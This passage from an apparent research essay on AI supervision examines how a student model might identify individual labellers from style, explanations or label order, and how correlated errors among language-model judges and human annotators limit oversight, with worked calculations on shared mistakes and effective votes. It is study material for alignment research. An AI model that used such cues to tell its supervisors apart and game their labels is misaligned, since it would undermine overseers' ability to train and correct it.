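The crowdworkers were easy to recognise because they wrote the questions as well as the answers. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who all labelled the same sentence pairs and explained each label, so the pairs themselves could not reveal who the annotator was. Given one label with its explanation, a classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 labels with their explanations from the same annotator, it was right 96% of the time.

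Explanations matter if the student reads them before it predicts the label. This happens when a language model learns to write a supervisor's reasoning and then the verdict, because during training it sees the supervisor's own reasoning before predicting the verdict. That reasoning may identify the supervisor and will often reveal the verdict. Putting the verdict first avoids both problems.

Supervisors that are themselves language models may be even easier to recognise. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell with very high accuracy which model had written a text, and that shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy.

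These results suggest which ways of collecting labels leave the loophole open:

| Way of collecting labels | Can the student tell who is labelling? |
|---|---|
| Supervisors write the questions they label | Often, from style and subject |
| Supervisors label only their own specialty | Often, from the subject |
| The student reads an explanation before predicting the label | Often |
| The student sees many labels from one supervisor together | Probably, if there are enough of them |
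| Each question goes to one random supervisor, who gives only a label | No, but a large student can memorize the labels |
| Every supervisor labels every question, in shuffled order, without explanations | No |

The developer still has to know who gave each label, because the penalty compares supervisors. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many open datasets of human preferences don't include annotator IDs. For one of them, HelpSteer2, it uses each annotation's position in the record as a stand-in for the ID. Scores in the first three positions were higher on average and varied less than scores in the other positions. Even the order of the labels can therefore carry information about how the labeller behaves, and developers would have to keep it out of the student's input.

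### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate supervisors agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if they chose at random |
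|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed with each other more often. On HELM, the agreement rate was about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Being from the same company added only two percentage points, so using supervisors from different companies would not make their errors independent.

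This measure leaves out the questions that only one of the two models gets wrong, but the averages in the paper's appendix allow a rough estimate of how much error a pair shares. On HELM, an average pair from different companies agrees on 69% of all questions, and on 24% of those that at least one model gets wrong. If *U* is the share of questions that at least one gets wrong, then

$$1-U+0.24\,U=0.69$$

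so *U* is about 0.41, and the two models give the same wrong answer on about 10% of all questions. Since that is 60% of the questions both get wrong, both are wrong on about 16%. Each model is then wrong on about 29% of questions, the average of 41% and 16%, and shares roughly a third of its errors with the other. For the more accurate pairs, the same calculation gives 45%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy directly:

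$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often the two models agree, calculated from the probabilities they give to every option. *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often they would agree if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65.3% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3). If they agree on 80%, κ<sub>*p*</sub> is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A κ<sub>*p*</sub> of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

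Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes were. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Goel and colleagues also repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Students improved less when they were more similar to their supervisors (correlation −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). This makes sense if students use what they already know to correct their supervisors' errors, because a student with the same misconception can't correct it. The evidence is only correlational, as they acknowledge.

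### How much error a penalty could reach

Results from pairs of models don't show what happens in a larger pool, where the majority can be wrong even if some models disagree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine language models from seven families judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

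| | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Average judge is wrong | 32.5% |
| Best judge is wrong | 28.2% |
| Majority vote is wrong | 28.0% |
| All nine judges give the same wrong label | 2.9% |

If these nine judges supervised a student, and an invariance penalty removed every quirk without doing any damage, the student would answer as the majority does and be wrong on 28.0% of questions. A student that copied an average judge would be wrong on 32.5%, so the penalty would remove 4.5 points of error, or about 14% of the total.

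The estimate assumes that the student can't tell the judges apart, that it learns only from their labels and that the people's majority is right. It also assumes that the penalty can do no better than the majority's answer. Ordinary training with equal numbers of labels from each judge would reach the same answer, so the 14% is not an advantage over balancing.

All nine judges gave the same wrong label on only 2.9% of questions, so about 91% of the average judge's errors are on questions where at least one judge disagreed. This may make the assumption about the majority seem too pessimistic, but correcting those errors requires knowing which judge to believe. A variance penalty in effect changes the weights in a vote, and Kohli tested several ways of choosing weights. The best, which used the answer key, was right on 72.4% of questions, compared with 72.0% for the plain majority. Dawid and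 Skene's method, which doesn't use the key, was right on 70.7%. If the judges had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right on about 94%.

On a second dataset, the best judge scored 84.2% and the majority vote 77.7%. Using that judge alone would have added 6.5 points, but identifying it requires trusted labels. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the best model scored 90.5% and the majority vote 84.3%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

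Kohli also expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

where *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 independent votes. However many similar judges we add, the number can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Having the judges reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, and keeping only the best judge from each family also left fewer effective votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.206, in a different panel, where ten judges were worth about 3.5. There too, varying the model family, the prompt or the training seed did not get rid of the shared errors.

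### More people with the same background

People's errors overlap less than those of language models. In Kohli's data, ten people's labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. This probably overstates their independence, because their own majority label was treated as the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct.

Some mistakes are that common. Macdonald, Germine and colleagues (2017), in *Dispelling the Myth*, surveyed Americans about misconceptions about the brain and learning. Among the general public, 93% believed the misconception that people learn better when teaching matches their preferred "learning style", such as visual or auditory. So did 76% of educators and 78% of people who had taken many courses on the brain. The participants were volunteers on a website, so the exact percentages may not hold for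 each group as a whole.

Suppose we hire randomly chosen educators to label this claim as true or false. With three of them, there is a 44% chance that all three call it true and an 85% chance that at least two do. With 101, at least one will almost certainly dissent, but the majority will almost certainly still be wrong. So with more educators, an error shared by all the supervisors becomes one shared by most of them. As in the example where two of three supervisors shared an error, an invariance penalty can't show that the minority is right.

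Adding people to a group improves its pooled estimate when their mistakes are unrelated, because those mistakes tend to cancel out. *Making better decisions in groups* explains that people with similar past experience make correlated errors, so beyond a certain point enlarging the group hardly improves the estimate. A different background helps only if it is relevant to the question. Courses on the brain evidently did little to dispel the belief in learning styles.

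Doctors and language models seem to complement each other better. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger et al., 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases. Single physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and groups of five in 22%. Part of that gain may come from list length, because groups could list several diagnoses and a single physician could name only one. Individual models listed the correct diagnosis in 31% to 51% of the cases that a single physician missed, and in 17% to 32% of those that a group of five missed. Adding the best model to a group of physicians improved the group's diagnoses more than adding another physician did.

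This supports choosing supervisors with different information or training, as with the second camera in the vault. The benefit came from pooling the diagnoses and giving more weight to the more accurate sources. The researchers set those weights using cases with known answers.

### When nobody has the answer key

All these measurements need an answer key written by people. In Zöller and colleagues' study, the doctors who submitted the cases provided the correct diagnoses, and a panel of other doctors checked them. If the whole profession mistook a rare cancer for a harmless cyst, the key would list it as a cyst, and a doctor who wrote "cyst" would count as correct. The figures therefore leave out errors that the supervisors share with the people who wrote the key, and these are the errors that matter most in ELK.

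Faulty answer keys can also make shared error look more common than it is. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that wrong labels or bad questions accounted for most of the models' supposed errors on most of the older benchmarks it examined. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports faults in the answer key of MMLU-Pro, one of the two benchmarks Goel and colleagues used to find that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

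Such faults could produce part of that trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 of 100 questions, and two models both answer those 3 correctly. They also both get 20 other questions wrong, and give the same wrong answer on 10 of them. By Kim and colleagues' measure, they agree on 13 of 23 apparent errors, or 57%. Now suppose both models improve until they share only 2 questions that both really get wrong, and give the same wrong answer on 1 of them. They agree on 4 of 5 apparent errors, or 80%, although their genuine mistakes are no more alike than before. Nobody appears to have worked out how much of the measured trend comes from faults in the key.

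Even a perfect answer key would cover only questions that people can settle. Shared errors may be more common on questions that nobody can check, and Kohli's data show some sign of this. Of the 51 questions that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. But on 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people chose the supposedly correct label, so it is doubtful whether the judges were wrong on those questions.

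Forecasting comes closer to ELK, because forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcome. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three language models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the typical 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from shared bad luck. If two forecasters sensibly give an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, both make the same large error without sharing a misconception. Events also eventually settle forecasting questions, whereas if a thief replaces the diamond with a fake that nobody ever examines, no later event will show that the guards' labels were wrong.
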